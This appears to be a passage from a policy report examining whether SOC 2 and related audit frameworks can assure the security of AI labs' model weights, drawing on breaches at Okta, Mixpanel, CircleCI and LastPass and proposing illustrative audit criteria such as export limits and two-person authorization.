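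A customer who read that phrase might expect the examination to include the support system. But in Okta's first announcement of the breach, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, Bradbury (2023) stressed that the support system was "separate from the production Okta service". If management drew the system boundary along the same line, the auditor had no reason to examine the support system. Okta also describes the records its investigators searched as a vendor's logs, so even with a wider boundary, management might have carved out the vendor that supplied the system.

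Testing might not have caught the problem anyway. The SOC 2 criteria do not mention browser profiles, and Okta blocked personal Google profiles on its laptops only after the breach, so an auditor would have had no such rule to test. An auditor could also have sampled Okta's log reviews and found every one on time, even if the reviewers were always checking the wrong kind of entry. An AI lab could make the same mistake by setting an alarm for downloads from its model library but not for direct reads of the same files from disk.

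Okta's customers can get its SOC 2 report, so they could check whether the auditor had tested the controls that failed in the breach, but Okta's confidentiality agreement would stop them from freely publishing the answer. Okta also hired a forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, which found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already identified. Okta offers the firm's report to customers and partners.

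### A theft at a supplier

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used the website for its API. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel and exported information about some of those developers. The attack began with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *Mixpanel incident* (2025) says that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" and that the attacker did not obtain any chats, passwords or API keys.

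The dates are clearer here than for Okta. OpenAI's Type II report for July 2025 to June 2026 covers the month of the theft, but a customer who checked the portal in November 2025 could have found at most the report for the first half of that year. The later report includes the privacy category, so OpenAI's controls over developers' personal information were relevant to it.

OpenAI's auditor would not normally test the ability of Mixpanel's employees to recognize a phishing message, whether OpenAI carved out Mixpanel as a subservice organization or treated it as an ordinary vendor.

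OpenAI's statement about its own systems can be accurate, and the auditor's opinion favourable, even though a thief obtained information that users had given OpenAI. The loss was small because OpenAI had given its supplier, Mixpanel, little of value. It would be far greater if a lab gave a supplier its model weights.

### Controls that were in place and too weak

CircleCI automatically builds and tests other companies' software, so it stores keys to its customers' systems. According to CircleCI (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. The engineer had already logged in with two-factor authentication. The malware stole that login session, so the attacker could impersonate the engineer without a password or second factor.

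The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could now create them too. On 22 December the attacker copied customers' keys and tokens from CircleCI's databases. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from a running program. The company learned of a problem a week later, when a customer noticed suspicious activity.

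CircleCI's *Continuous integration that you can trust* announces a SOC 2 Type II report and says the company's reports cover "everything from how we encrypt our customer’s data to how we train our employees". CircleCI's *SOC 2 and FedRAMP Reports* describes SOC 2 as an addition to a 2018 US government authorization. Neither shows that a Type II report covered December 2022, so CircleCI's SOC status at the time of the breach is the least certain of the five.

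If an auditor did examine that period, it could have correctly reported that CircleCI used antivirus software, two-factor login and encryption. All three are standard controls in a SOC 2 examination, and the attacker got past all of them. CircleCI's *Your security is our priority* tells customers that Type II compliance means the company follows the policies "necessary to reduce risks", but a company could follow such policies and still lose its customers' keys.

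The stolen encryption keys are especially relevant to model weights. A server has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model, so a thief with enough access to the server could copy the decrypted weights from memory. An auditor who confirmed that the lab encrypts its weights on disk would not have tested for this. CircleCI's own remedies went beyond encryption. It limited production access to a very small group, asked those employees for extra proof of identity, and planned to make permissions expire sooner.

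LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted vaults, had two intrusions in 2022. SC Media's *LastPass hit with 1.2 million fine after 2022 data breach* reports that in August an attacker got into the work laptop of an employee in Europe and took source code and technical information from the development environment. A boundary that excluded non-production systems, as METR's does, would not have covered that environment. The second intrusion exposed customers' personal data, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that a hacker also stole a copy of the encrypted vaults.

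The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company's British arm £1,228,283. In the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), the regulator found that the theft had affected 1,631,410 UK customers and blamed two practices:

- LastPass let employees open their work accounts on personal devices. Some of these accounts contained the decryption keys for customers' personal data.
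- LastPass let employees link their work and personal accounts, so that a single master password opened both.

A thief who captured that password on an employee's home computer could therefore have reached the company's most sensitive keys. According to the ICO, the infringements lasted three years, until LastPass finished giving all its employees company-owned mobile devices in December 2024.

When LastPass announced a SOC 2 Type II report, it called the report "proof positive" that its business customers had put their trust in a company committed to security and privacy. LastPass still belonged to LogMeIn at the time, and LogMeIn began to split off its password business at the end of 2021, so the announcement came before the 2022 thefts. In 2025, the ICO listed SOC 2 Type II among LastPass's current credentials. LastPass described its examination as annual, so a report probably covered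 2022 too, but the ICO's listing and LastPass's description don't prove that.

If a report covered 2022, the auditor may have found nothing wrong with the use of personal devices, because LastPass allowed it. An auditor who tests whether employees follow a policy will record no exception if they follow a flawed one. A SOC 2 auditor judges a company against its own commitments, but the ICO applied UK law, which requires security "appropriate to the risk" whatever the company has promised. The ICO also knew how the attack had turned out.

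LastPass encrypts each vault with a key made from the customer's master password, which it never stores, so a thief who copies the vaults still has to guess the passwords one customer at a time. Model weights can't be protected this way because an AI lab has to be able to decrypt its own weights, so anyone who gains the lab's full access can decrypt them too.

### Comparing the five

| Company | SOC 2 report | What failed | Likely place in the examination |
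|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2026) | Type I, as of 1 August 2025 | A researcher's personal cloud server exposed a key | Outside the boundary and after the date |
| Okta (2023) | Type II in the same financial year; exact period not stated | A personal browser profile held a work password; log searches missed the downloads | Possibly outside the boundary, at a supplier, or both |
| OpenAI (2025) | Type II, July 2025 to June 2026 | A supplier fell for phishing | At a supplier |
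| CircleCI (2022) | Type II; period not established | Malware stole a session that had passed two-factor login | Controls in place but too weak |
| LastPass (2022) | Type II before and after the thefts; period not established | Employees could open sensitive accounts on personal devices | A policy that was too weak |

No auditor of these companies is known to have missed, through an unlucky sample, a control failure that then let the attacker in. This may have happened somewhere, but few people have both the auditor's tests and the detailed account of the breach needed to recognize it. The five cases therefore can't show whether larger samples would have helped, though in most of them the trouble seems to lie in what the company chose to examine or how strong its controls were.

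The attackers at Okta and CircleCI used access that each company had good reason to grant to a person or a piece of software. In a quarterly access review, a reviewer would have correctly approved the CircleCI engineer's access. Requiring two people to approve exports would protect model weights better against this kind of attack, because even a properly authorized account could not export them alone.

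Customers alerted both Okta and CircleCI to their breaches, because the attackers had used what they stole against those customers. A thief who copied a lab's weights could run the model on private machines, and no customer would see anything unusual. A lab therefore has to rely much more than these firms did on detecting the theft directly.

### Reports that may not reflect real testing

It is reasonable to assume that the auditors in the five cases above did the work they described. An anonymous writer has challenged that assumption for hundreds of other reports (DeepDelver, *Delve*, March 2026). DeepDelver accuses Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms only signed. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they had achieved full compliance.

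The allegations against Delve draw on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports, according to *The Delve Scandal*, an article by Captain Compliance, another company in the field. The analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports and 259 Type II reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* claims that 493 of the 494 were nearly identical and shared the same typing error.

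Delve disputes the allegations. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, calling the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". WeMoral reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed, but neither event establishes that the allegations are true. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but considered them specific enough to take seriously.

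Delve's explanation, the use of templates, could account for some of the evidence, but it explains identical test results much less well. METR's report also contains stock phrases that fit METR badly, and two companies with the same cloud provider can reasonably describe the same control in the same words. But companies hire different numbers of people, change their software at different rates and make different mistakes, so real tests should produce different sample sizes and exceptions.

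A regulator or peer reviewer could look for untested reports by checking how often each audit firm finds exceptions. Suppose that honest examinations find at least one exception at one company in five. An audit firm that examined 20 unrelated companies would then have only about a 1% chance of finding none (0.8^20). A perfect record would be a good reason to ask for the firm's working papers, though it would not prove fraud, because the firm might have unusually careful clients. No single customer could do this check, since each one normally sees only its own suppliers' reports.

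Low prices and fast delivery are warning signs that customers can see for themselves. Captain Compliance reports that some of Delve's clients paid $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. According to WeMoral, Delve promised in days what normally takes six to twelve months. Software can collect evidence quickly, but it cannot shorten a three-month period of operating controls to a week. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed report may be liable for it.

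In the opinion piece *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026), who runs a business called Coverbase, treats the allegations as a sign of a wider gap between what a report contains and what happens inside the company. The gap is real, but it has two separate causes. If a report is fabricated, nobody tested the controls, and stricter supervision of auditors could help. If the controls worked as described and the attacker got past them anyway, as may have happened at CircleCI, even an honest auditor would have given the same opinion.

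### Does a SOC 2 report lower the risk of a breach?

No published study appears to have compared breach rates at similar companies with and without SOC 2 reports. Boritz and colleagues found that academic research on SOC 2 is rare.

A list of breached companies, however long, cannot show whether report holders are breached less often than other vendors, because most vendors that sell software to businesses probably hold a report. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 vendors hold one, and that 4% of the other 1,000 suffer a serious breach each year. The table shows what a journalist would find under three assumptions about the holders' breach rate.

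| If a SOC 2 report | Breached holders | Breached non-holders | Share of breached companies with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves the risk | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| makes no difference | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| doubles the risk | 720 | 40 | 95% |

In every row, most of the breached companies have a report, even in the row where reports prevent half the breaches at companies that hold them. The five cases above are even weaker evidence about whether reports prevent breaches, because this section includes only companies that had reports.

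A useful comparison would start with the breach rates of companies with and without SOC 2 reports, but the two groups differ in other ways. Companies with reports tend to have bigger customers and more valuable data, so they may attract more attackers. They may also notice more of their breaches, and their contracts may oblige them to disclose those breaches. These differences would make SOC 2 reports look useless or even harmful. However, companies that already take security seriously are more likely to pay for an examination, which would make the reports look more effective than they are.

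Researchers could reduce these problems by following the same companies before and after their first SOC 2 report and comparing them with similar companies that got theirs a few years later. The best opportunity would arise if a large buyer suddenly required reports from all its suppliers, because the suppliers would not have chosen when to get them. Insurance claims might measure harm better than press coverage does, since a company must tell its insurer about a breach to claim for it, even if it tells nobody else.

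Comparing report holders with one another would also help show whether exceptions in a company's access controls predict later break-ins. If companies with such exceptions suffered no more break-ins than companies without them, customers would have less reason to read the auditors' test results. Insurers may be well placed to make this comparison, because they can ask for the confidential report when they sell a policy and will hear about a breach when the client makes a claim.

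To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly breach rate from 4% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, any of these studies would need about 1,140 companies in each group for a year. There are enough software vendors for that, but ten AI labs would need more than a century to provide the data for one group. Evidence from ordinary vendors would only partly apply to the labs, because it would mostly concern customers' data rather than model weights. Still, someone who wanted a lab's weights might well begin with an employee's laptop, as the attackers at CircleCI and LastPass did.

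## Adding model-weight requirements to a SOC 2 examination

An AI lab could address both likely problems in these breaches, narrow examinations and weak controls, by having its auditor also apply requirements from outside AICPA's criteria. Accountants call this a SOC 2+ examination. According to Deloitte's *Third-party reporting proficiency with SOC 2+*, AICPA created SOC 2+ because some customers, particularly in health care and finance, must follow additional industry rules.

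### How a SOC 2+ examination works

As AICPA & CIMA's *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement* (2019) explains, a company may engage its auditor to examine additional subject matter and report on it against additional criteria, which must be suitable for the purpose.

Springs Hosting, a data-centre company in Colorado, has had such an examination. Its report, *Type 2 SOC 2 with HIPAA/HITECH* (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025 and combines the security category with "essential elements" of HIPAA and HITECH, two US laws that protect health information. The controls and tests for the security category fill about 115 pages. About 95 more pages list each legal requirement by its number in the regulations, with its own controls, tests and results.

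Many of the controls appear in both parts. For example, HIPAA requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to electronic health information. One of the controls Springs Hosting lists for this requirement is the annual risk assessment it also lists under CC9.2. It describes the assessment in the same words both times, without mentioning health information. The auditor inspected the completed assessment and found no exceptions. If a lab reused its general controls in this way, an auditor might accept an assessment of the risks to customers' data as an assessment of the risks to model weights.

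The auditor's opinion on Springs Hosting covers the HIPAA and HITECH requirements as well as the trust services criteria. Some companies offer only a mapping, a table that matches their SOC 2 controls to another framework's requirements. If management puts the table in the report's last section, for "other information", the auditor gives no opinion on it. A lab might match the requirement "two people approve every export of weights" to its control "employees log in with a password and a phone code". The match looks plausible because both concern access, but nobody has tested whether a second person approves exports. Readers can tell which arrangement a report uses by checking whether the auditor's opinion names the added requirements.

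Even an auditor's opinion can rest on weak evidence. Springs Hosting lists an annual penetration test by an outside firm among its HIPAA controls. The only procedure the auditor describes for this control is inspecting a security policy, with the result "No exceptions noted". Like OneMeta's incident response plan, a policy is not evidence that anything happened. The auditor did inspect the results of the vulnerability scans. Criteria for model weights should therefore also specify the minimum evidence required for each criterion.

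Management still makes most of the usual choices in a SOC 2+ examination. Springs Hosting was responsible for selecting the HIPAA and HITECH requirements, and a lab could likewise choose only the easier measures from a list of security measures. Adding criteria also does not automatically widen the system boundary. If a lab added a rule on encrypting weights to an examination of its API, the rule might not apply to weights in research storage unless it referred to every copy of the weights.

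### HITRUST, NIST and STAR

The best-known additions come from health care and cloud computing. HITRUST, a private organization, publishes a detailed set of security requirements that draws on HIPAA, ISO 27001 and other standards. Schellman's *HITRUST vs. SOC 2 + HITRUST* (2016), last updated in March 2026, describes how the auditor maps 150 of these requirements to the trust services criteria and gives an opinion on whether the company's controls meet them.

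HITRUST also issues its own certificates. For the most demanding one, assessors score the maturity of each control, and a company with gaps may still qualify if it has a plan to correct them. The certificate lasts two years, and in the second year the assessor may test as few as one control in each of 19 areas. In a SOC 2+ examination, by contrast, the auditor tests every applicable control each time and, in a Type II report, discloses the exceptions. That suits model weights better, because a planned fix, such as removing a former employee's access, does not protect the weights until it is made.

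A company with both a SOC 2 report and a HITRUST certification may include the certification results in the report, but Schellman says they go in the unaudited section. A SOC 2+ examination does not by itself produce a certificate, even when the added framework has one. Crowe's *A closer look* warns clients of this for both HITRUST and ISO 27001.

HITRUST's requirements also vary with a company's size, systems and legal duties. One company may have to meet only the first of three levels and another the third, yet both can say they have a "SOC 2 + HITRUST" report. A report "against RAND's recommendations" would be just as ambiguous unless the lab stated which of RAND's security levels it had aimed for.

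Companies can also add standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Crowe suggests that adding NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lets an organization "take credit for its existing controls". This is commercially attractive, but it may also mean that some companies can add the framework without improving their security much. Someone worried about weight theft would want criteria that at least some labs currently fail.

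The Cloud Security Alliance introduced its version, STAR Attestation, in 2014. In the announcement (Cloud Security Alliance, 2014), the president of an audit firm expected it to complement SOC 2 by adding cloud-specific material. The added criteria come from the alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, which has 197 control objectives in 17 areas, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*. STAR has two levels. At the first, a company completes a self-assessment questionnaire, as xAI did for Grok. The second, which includes STAR Attestation, requires an independent assessment.

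The Cloud Security Alliance (2022) released a sample report, drafted with AICPA's input, to show auditors what a SOC 2 report that includes its Cloud Controls Matrix should look like. A later version, *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), covers the security and availability categories together with the matrix. A similar sample report for model weights would save each accounting firm from inventing its own format and make the labs' reports easier to compare.

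### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance has since written an AI Controls Matrix and added a STAR for AI Attestation. Its *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) covers the accountants' competence and ethics, the scope and criteria of the work, and how to submit results to the alliance's public registry.

In its separate auditing guidelines for companies that train models, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that independent audits cover training environments. This instruction is in the guidance below the control, and the control itself requires only independent assessments "according to relevant standards at least annually". A lab that had commissioned a yearly audit of its API alone could argue that it met the control as written. The alliance also expects auditors to use their judgement in applying the guidance.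 A lab that wants readers to be sure about its training cluster should therefore make that line of guidance one of the added criteria in its SOC 2+ examination.

In its guidance on APIs, the Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to look for protections against model theft. These protections address outsiders who try to steal or reconstruct a model by sending it requests. They would not apply to an engineer who copies files out of research storage, because that doesn't involve the API.

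### What makes criteria suitable

An auditor can accept a list of requirements as criteria only if they are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, according to Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*. ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, reproduces an international definition that includes reliability, meaning that similarly qualified accountants should reach reasonably consistent results. International definitions are a good guide to American practice here. Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* reports that AICPA based its general rules for examinations on the international standard, ISAE 3000.

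Two auditors could both test a requirement such as "No employee can export weights without a second person's approval." They could disagree about whether a lab had met "The lab protects its weights strongly," even though that requirement is relevant.

The criteria have to be complete only for the matter under examination. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4043 Audit Criteria* explains that if the available criteria suit only one aspect of a subject, an auditor can examine just that aspect. The auditor may then have to make clear that the report does not cover the whole subject. A lab could therefore obtain an opinion on only its export limits. That opinion would be useful, provided it was titled "export limits" and not "model-weight security", which would be misleading.

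Unlike other lists, AICPA's own criteria are presumed suitable. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that criteria are suitable "by definition" if they are issued by a body that AICPA's governing council has designated. The committee responsible for the trust services criteria is such a body, and it asked for public comments before issuing them. FRAS Canada's *How do I determine if the reporting criteria are suitable* says that, under the Canadian standard, auditors cannot presume that criteria are suitable if they are neither established nor set by law. It also warns that high-level principles may lack the detail an auditor needs.

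AICPA could remove this uncertainty by adopting criteria for model weights itself, though it might be slow. The attestation rules it is now drafting for sustainability information would take effect in June 2029, three years after the comment period closed, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. The label "suitable" also doesn't ensure that criteria are strong, since AICPA's present criteria have it and a lab can meet them with a password and a phone code.

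### Three places to find criteria

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights is the most relevant source because it is about weight theft. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the software people use to access the models. An auditor would need figures before testing any of these, since ten systems might be a limited number at one lab but most of the network at another.

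RAND's benchmarks for each security level are more specific. An auditor could give an opinion on whether a lab had put the SL3 benchmarks in place, but could not responsibly say that the lab "is SL3", because RAND defines SL3 by the kinds of attackers the lab could stop, and no examination can establish that.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a list that an auditor could use. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. For weights that a company has not released, the code's measures include:

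- a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights
- monitoring of access to those devices, with alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
- a review at least every six months of which people and software have access
- limits on how much data can leave through the software that handles the weights

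An auditor could test most of these with little rewriting. But signatories may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible in a code for companies with very different systems, but the auditor would have to decide whether the replacement is as good, and two auditors might well disagree. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Different models do well on different tests, so "less capable" would need a definition too.

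A lab's own framework fits its systems best but is the least objective, because the lab writes the standard it has to meet. Some of Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, such as second-person authorization, are specific enough to test, but its overall aim of being "highly protected" against most attackers is too vague. ASL-3 excludes the strongest state attackers, but it can still be suitable if the auditor's report makes the exclusion as prominent as the opinion. The report should also give the framework's version and date, since a lab could otherwise relax its rules between two examinations and receive the same favourable opinion.

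None of the three would work unchanged. The EU code has the most usable list, RAND's levels would help decide how strict each item should be, and the lab knows which systems the criteria have to cover.

### Three illustrative criteria

The criteria below are invented to illustrate the form. "Covered models" means those that the lab lists in its confidential report.

| Illustrative criterion | Control | Test | Exception |
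|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory.** The lab keeps a complete, current record of every stored copy of a covered model's weights, including checkpoints and copies held by other organizations. | Storage software records each new copy, and the security team searches for unrecorded copies every week. | The auditor searches storage systems of its own choosing and looks up every copy it finds in the inventory. It also asks outside holders to confirm their copies. | A copy missing from the inventory, or a recorded copy that nobody can find or prove deleted |
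| **Bulk export.** Nobody can move a covered model's weights out of the lab's protected systems in less than 30 days, unless the lab has approved the export. | Network equipment limits the total outgoing data and alerts the security team to attempts to exceed the limit. | A specialist tries to send out a large dummy file by several routes. The auditor checks every change to the limit during the period. | A route that exceeds the limit, an unapproved change, or an alert that nobody investigated |
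| **Two-person authorization.** No one person can read or export a covered model's unencrypted weights alone. | The system grants temporary access only after a second authorized person approves the stated reason. | The auditor lists every account able to read the weights, tries to gain access with one approval, and matches access logs to approvals. | An account that can bypass the approval, or a person who approves their own request |

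The inventory is closest to CC6.1, which covers protecting information assets. The export limit is closest to CC6.7, and the authorization rule to CC6.3. Each added criterion removes a choice that the AICPA leaves to management.

The inventory depends on what counts as a copy. Engineers often compress a model by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the files to a quarter of their size and usually reduces performance only slightly. They also split models across hundreds of files and train altered versions for particular tasks. The criterion should therefore cover any set of files from which someone could rebuild a model that works nearly as well as the original.

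A low error rate in the inventory also gives little assurance. If one copy in 2,000 is missing from the inventory and sits on a server that the whole company can read, that copy alone could justify a qualified opinion. The auditor has to ask who could have accessed it and for how long. Searching the lab's systems won't find a copy on an employee's private drive, so the inventory is useful only in combination with the other two criteria.

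If copying *W* bytes of weights must take at least *T* seconds, the export limit can be at most *W*/*T* bytes per second. For one terabyte and 30 days, that is about 0.39 megabytes per second. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only seven and a half days at that rate, so *W* should be the size of the smallest version worth stealing. The limit also has to apply to all exits combined, because with ten exits each allowed 0.39 megabytes per second, the uncompressed weights could leave in three days.

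A serving fleet that sends customers a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at roughly four bytes each, exceeds the limit tenfold. The lab would need a separate rule for this traffic, such as allowing only model-generated text to leave, and the auditor would have to test whether a thief could hide pieces of the weights in the traffic. The lab could more easily apply the simple limit to research storage, which doesn't serve customers.

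For two-person authorization, the auditor should start with the administrators. Anyone who can change the approval software on their own can turn off the rule, copy the weights and turn the rule back on. Someone who controls two accounts can also get around the rule, as can an automated program that reads the weights without approval. A serving fleet has to load the weights thousands of times a day, so the lab would approve the program that loads them once and then require two people to approve any change to it.

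### Public criteria and secret settings

Secret criteria would rule out a general-use report, because AICPA's standards require criteria to be available to a report's readers. Without the criteria, readers could not interpret a conclusion that the controls met them.

Publishing the criteria gives attackers some information. A thief who read the three above would know to prepare for a slow theft and to recruit two employees instead of one, though a capable attacker would probably assume this anyway. Only the confidential report would identify which machines hold the weights, who can approve a request and what sets off an alert.

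The figures are the hardest part to publish, but publishing minimums works better than keeping the figures secret. If the published minimum time for copying the weights is 30 days and a lab's real limit makes it take a year, the public can rely on the 30 days without attackers learning the real figure. A lab might prefer a criterion that says copying must take "at least the time that management has set", with the time kept secret. This would also hide the figure from attackers, but the public couldn't rely on it, because a lab could meet the criterion by setting the time at an hour.

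Criteria for defending against the most capable states could themselves be sensitive, because a requirement to block an obscure attack would reveal that the defenders know about the attack. The auditor could examine those requirements separately for a restricted report and leave them out of the published audit opinion.

### Who could carry out the tests

An accounting firm can match approvals to access logs with ordinary audit skills. Finding every route out of a computing cluster requires security engineers, and judging whether someone could rebuild a model from a set of files requires knowledge of machine learning. Large accounting firms employ security engineers, but few of them are likely to have defended a frontier lab against a state.

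The auditor may bring in specialists for this work. Under AICPA's standards, the auditor must evaluate their competence and objectivity, understand their work well enough to judge it, and take full responsibility for the opinion. A favourable opinion normally does not mention the specialists, so readers would not know from it whether an experienced attack team or a junior accountant had tested the export limit. The confidential description of the tests should therefore identify who did the technical work.

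HITRUST offers one way to set a minimum standard for assessors. According to Schellman, an accounting firm needs a licence to use HITRUST's requirements in a SOC 2+ report, and only assessors that HITRUST has approved can carry out its certifications. Whoever published criteria for model weights could similarly license only firms that had shown they could run the tests, perhaps by having them find copies of weights and exits planted in a practice network.

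Qualified specialists may be hard to find outside the labs and the security companies that sell to them. Someone who helped design a lab's defences last year should not test them this year. A specialist who documents every way to move data out of the systems that hold the weights also becomes a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. The lab can reduce this risk by using only dummy files in the tests, keeping the specialist's notes on its own premises and applying the two-person rule to the specialist as well.

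## SOC for Cybersecurity as an entity-wide alternative

Even with added criteria, a SOC 2 examination covers a system that serves customers. AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination normally covers an entire organization, and any organization can commission one, including a lab with no customers. AICPA released the accountants' guide to this examination on 26 April 2017, according to FEI Daily's *Cybersecurity Examinations Paper*.

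### The description, the assertion and the opinion

The accountant examines the organization's cybersecurity risk management programme, which is the set of policies, processes and controls that protect its information and systems and help it detect and recover from attacks it fails to prevent.

AICPA's *Overview of Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting Framework* (2017) divides a SOC for Cybersecurity report into management's description of the programme, management's assertion, and the accountant's opinion. The assertion and the opinion address whether the description follows AICPA's criteria and whether the controls were effective in achieving the organization's cybersecurity objectives. The accountant usually judges the controls over a period, but AICPA's *Appendix F-2* has model wording for a report that, like a SOC 2 Type I report, covers only their design.

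SOC for Cybersecurity uses different description criteria from SOC 2. AICPA's *Cybersecurity risk management reporting framework* sorts them into nine groups, which cover the business, the sensitive information at risk, the cybersecurity objectives, the factors that raise or lower the risk, governance, risk assessment, communication, monitoring, and the controls. In EisnerAmper's 2020 webinar *An Introduction to "SOC for Cybersecurity"*, Rod Smith, a partner at the accounting firm who helped develop the examination, warned companies that they must address all nine.

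Management also chooses the control criteria. It may use the trust services criteria for security, availability and confidentiality, or another suitable set, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO 27001. Outside criteria can therefore replace AICPA's own, rather than supplement them as in a SOC 2+ examination. A lab could have its accountant judge the whole company against criteria written for protecting model weights, if the accountant accepted them as suitable.

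### Compared with SOC 2 and SOC 3

| | SOC 2 | SOC 3 | SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A system that serves customers | The same system | The whole organization's programme, unless management narrows it |
| Objectives | Service commitments and system requirements | The same | Cybersecurity objectives that management sets for the organization |
| Suppliers | Carved out or included | Carved out or included | Included |
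| Description | Full, with an opinion on it | Short, with no separate opinion | An account of the programme, with an opinion on it |
| Significant incidents | Disclosed | No section for them | Disclosed |
| Tests and results | In Type II reports | Omitted | Omitted |
| Intended readers | Named classes of informed readers | Anyone | Anyone, unless the accountant restricts the report |

A SOC for Cybersecurity report mainly improves on a SOC 3 report for the public by including management's description and information about incidents. Management cannot freely choose what to put in the description, because the accountant gives an opinion on it as well as on the controls, as Wood and Gill note in *Effective SOC reporting*, a guide from the accounting firm RSM.

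AICPA reproduces the rule on incidents, DC6, in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Request for Comment on Proposed Rule* (2022). Under DC6, management must give the same details as in a SOC 2 report for any incident that significantly impaired its cybersecurity objectives and that it identified in the twelve months before the end of the period. If a lab discovered in 2026 that someone had copied its weights in 2024, the theft would belong in the 2026 report.

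### Research systems and the lab's own assets

A SOC for Cybersecurity examination of the whole company covers research storage unless management excludes it, whereas a SOC 2 examination of an API covers it only if management adds it. The accountant also has more power to object, because the AICPA requires the description to address all the controls within the organization's programme. If a lab described the defences of its API but not those of its training cluster, the description would be incomplete and the accountant could refuse to call it fair.

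The cybersecurity objectives can also cover property unrelated to customers. AICPA's *Cybersecurity objectives* includes protecting "proprietary information" in the confidentiality objective, and model weights are among the most valuable proprietary information an AI lab has. DC2 also requires management to disclose the principal types of sensitive information the organization creates, stores or uses, so a lab would find it hard to justify listing customers' prompts but not its weights.

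Some of what a lab has to describe could help an attacker. The description criteria cover the organization's IT infrastructure and network characteristics. In its letter, AICPA endorses weighing readers' need for information about an incident against the danger of giving attackers something to exploit, and a lab would presumably decide what to disclose about its network the same way. If a lab and its accountant thought readers were likely to misunderstand the report, they could also agree to restrict it, but the public would then lose most of the benefit.

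### How much management still controls

Management can narrow the examination to one system, business unit or function. The AICPA guide's chapter *Responding to Assessed Risks and Obtaining Evidence* has a section on examinations that address only a portion of the programme. A lab could limit the examination to its API business, which would again exclude research storage. Readers should therefore check whether the accountant's report covers the whole company or only part of it.

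Management also sets the objectives, and the AICPA accepts that they vary with an organization's appetite for risk. A normal confidentiality objective would be "We protect confidential information from unauthorized access." This covers model weights, but it is so vague that the accountant has to decide whether a phone-based login code is enough protection. DC4 requires management to describe how it sets and approves its objectives, so readers may learn whether the board of directors approved this one.

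A wider examination can also be less thorough. According to Smith, the scope grew during development until it covered nearly everything related to information security, so the accountant has some leeway over what to test. If a lab had 200 storage systems and its accountant checked access to 25 of them at random, the sample would have only a 12.5% chance of including the one that held the research copies of the weights. An accountant who planned the tests around the biggest risks would pick that system deliberately, but would have a much stronger reason to do so if the objectives mentioned weights.

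SOC for Cybersecurity may handle suppliers no better than a carve-out does. AICPA holds management responsible for every control in the programme, even if a supplier operates it, so the opinion does not depend on a stated assumption that the cloud provider did its part. The accountant assesses how the organization manages its suppliers and, where the risk calls for it, gets evidence from the suppliers themselves. Smith agreed that nobody could give a useful opinion on the subject without including suppliers, but he called the result "a bit of an unholy compromise" because the working group never settled how an accountant would get that evidence. A large cloud provider that turns away a lab's SOC 2 auditor has no more reason to admit an accountant doing a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, who would probably end up reading the provider's own SOC 2 report.

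The report also leaves out the auditor's tests, which is more serious. AICPA's *Illustrative Cybersecurity Risk Management Report* has one section each for the assertion, the accountant's report and the description, and none for tests. Smith explained that the scope is so broad that testing every control each time would be impractical, and that attackers could use the results to find weaknesses. He compared a SOC 2 report to an open poker hand because readers can see each test and disagree with the auditor's conclusion. In SOC for Cybersecurity, the evidence stays in the accountant's files, as it does in an audit of financial statements.

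A SOC for Cybersecurity report omits the accountant's tests, so informed readers learn less from it than from a SOC 2 report. A SOC 3 report also omits the tests, but a customer can ask for the SOC 2 report behind it. SOC for Cybersecurity has no detailed companion report. If an accountant concluded that a lab's staff responded to alarms after inspecting only a written policy, neither a customer nor a regulator could learn that from the report.

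### Few signs of use

When the SOC for Cybersecurity examination was new, Journal of Accountancy's *Cybersecurity* (2017) reported that three firms, BDO, Crowe Horwath and LBMC, planned to offer it and expected the framework to be widely adopted eventually. Mark Burnette of LBMC predicted that its use would spread as companies commissioned the examination because their business partners had.

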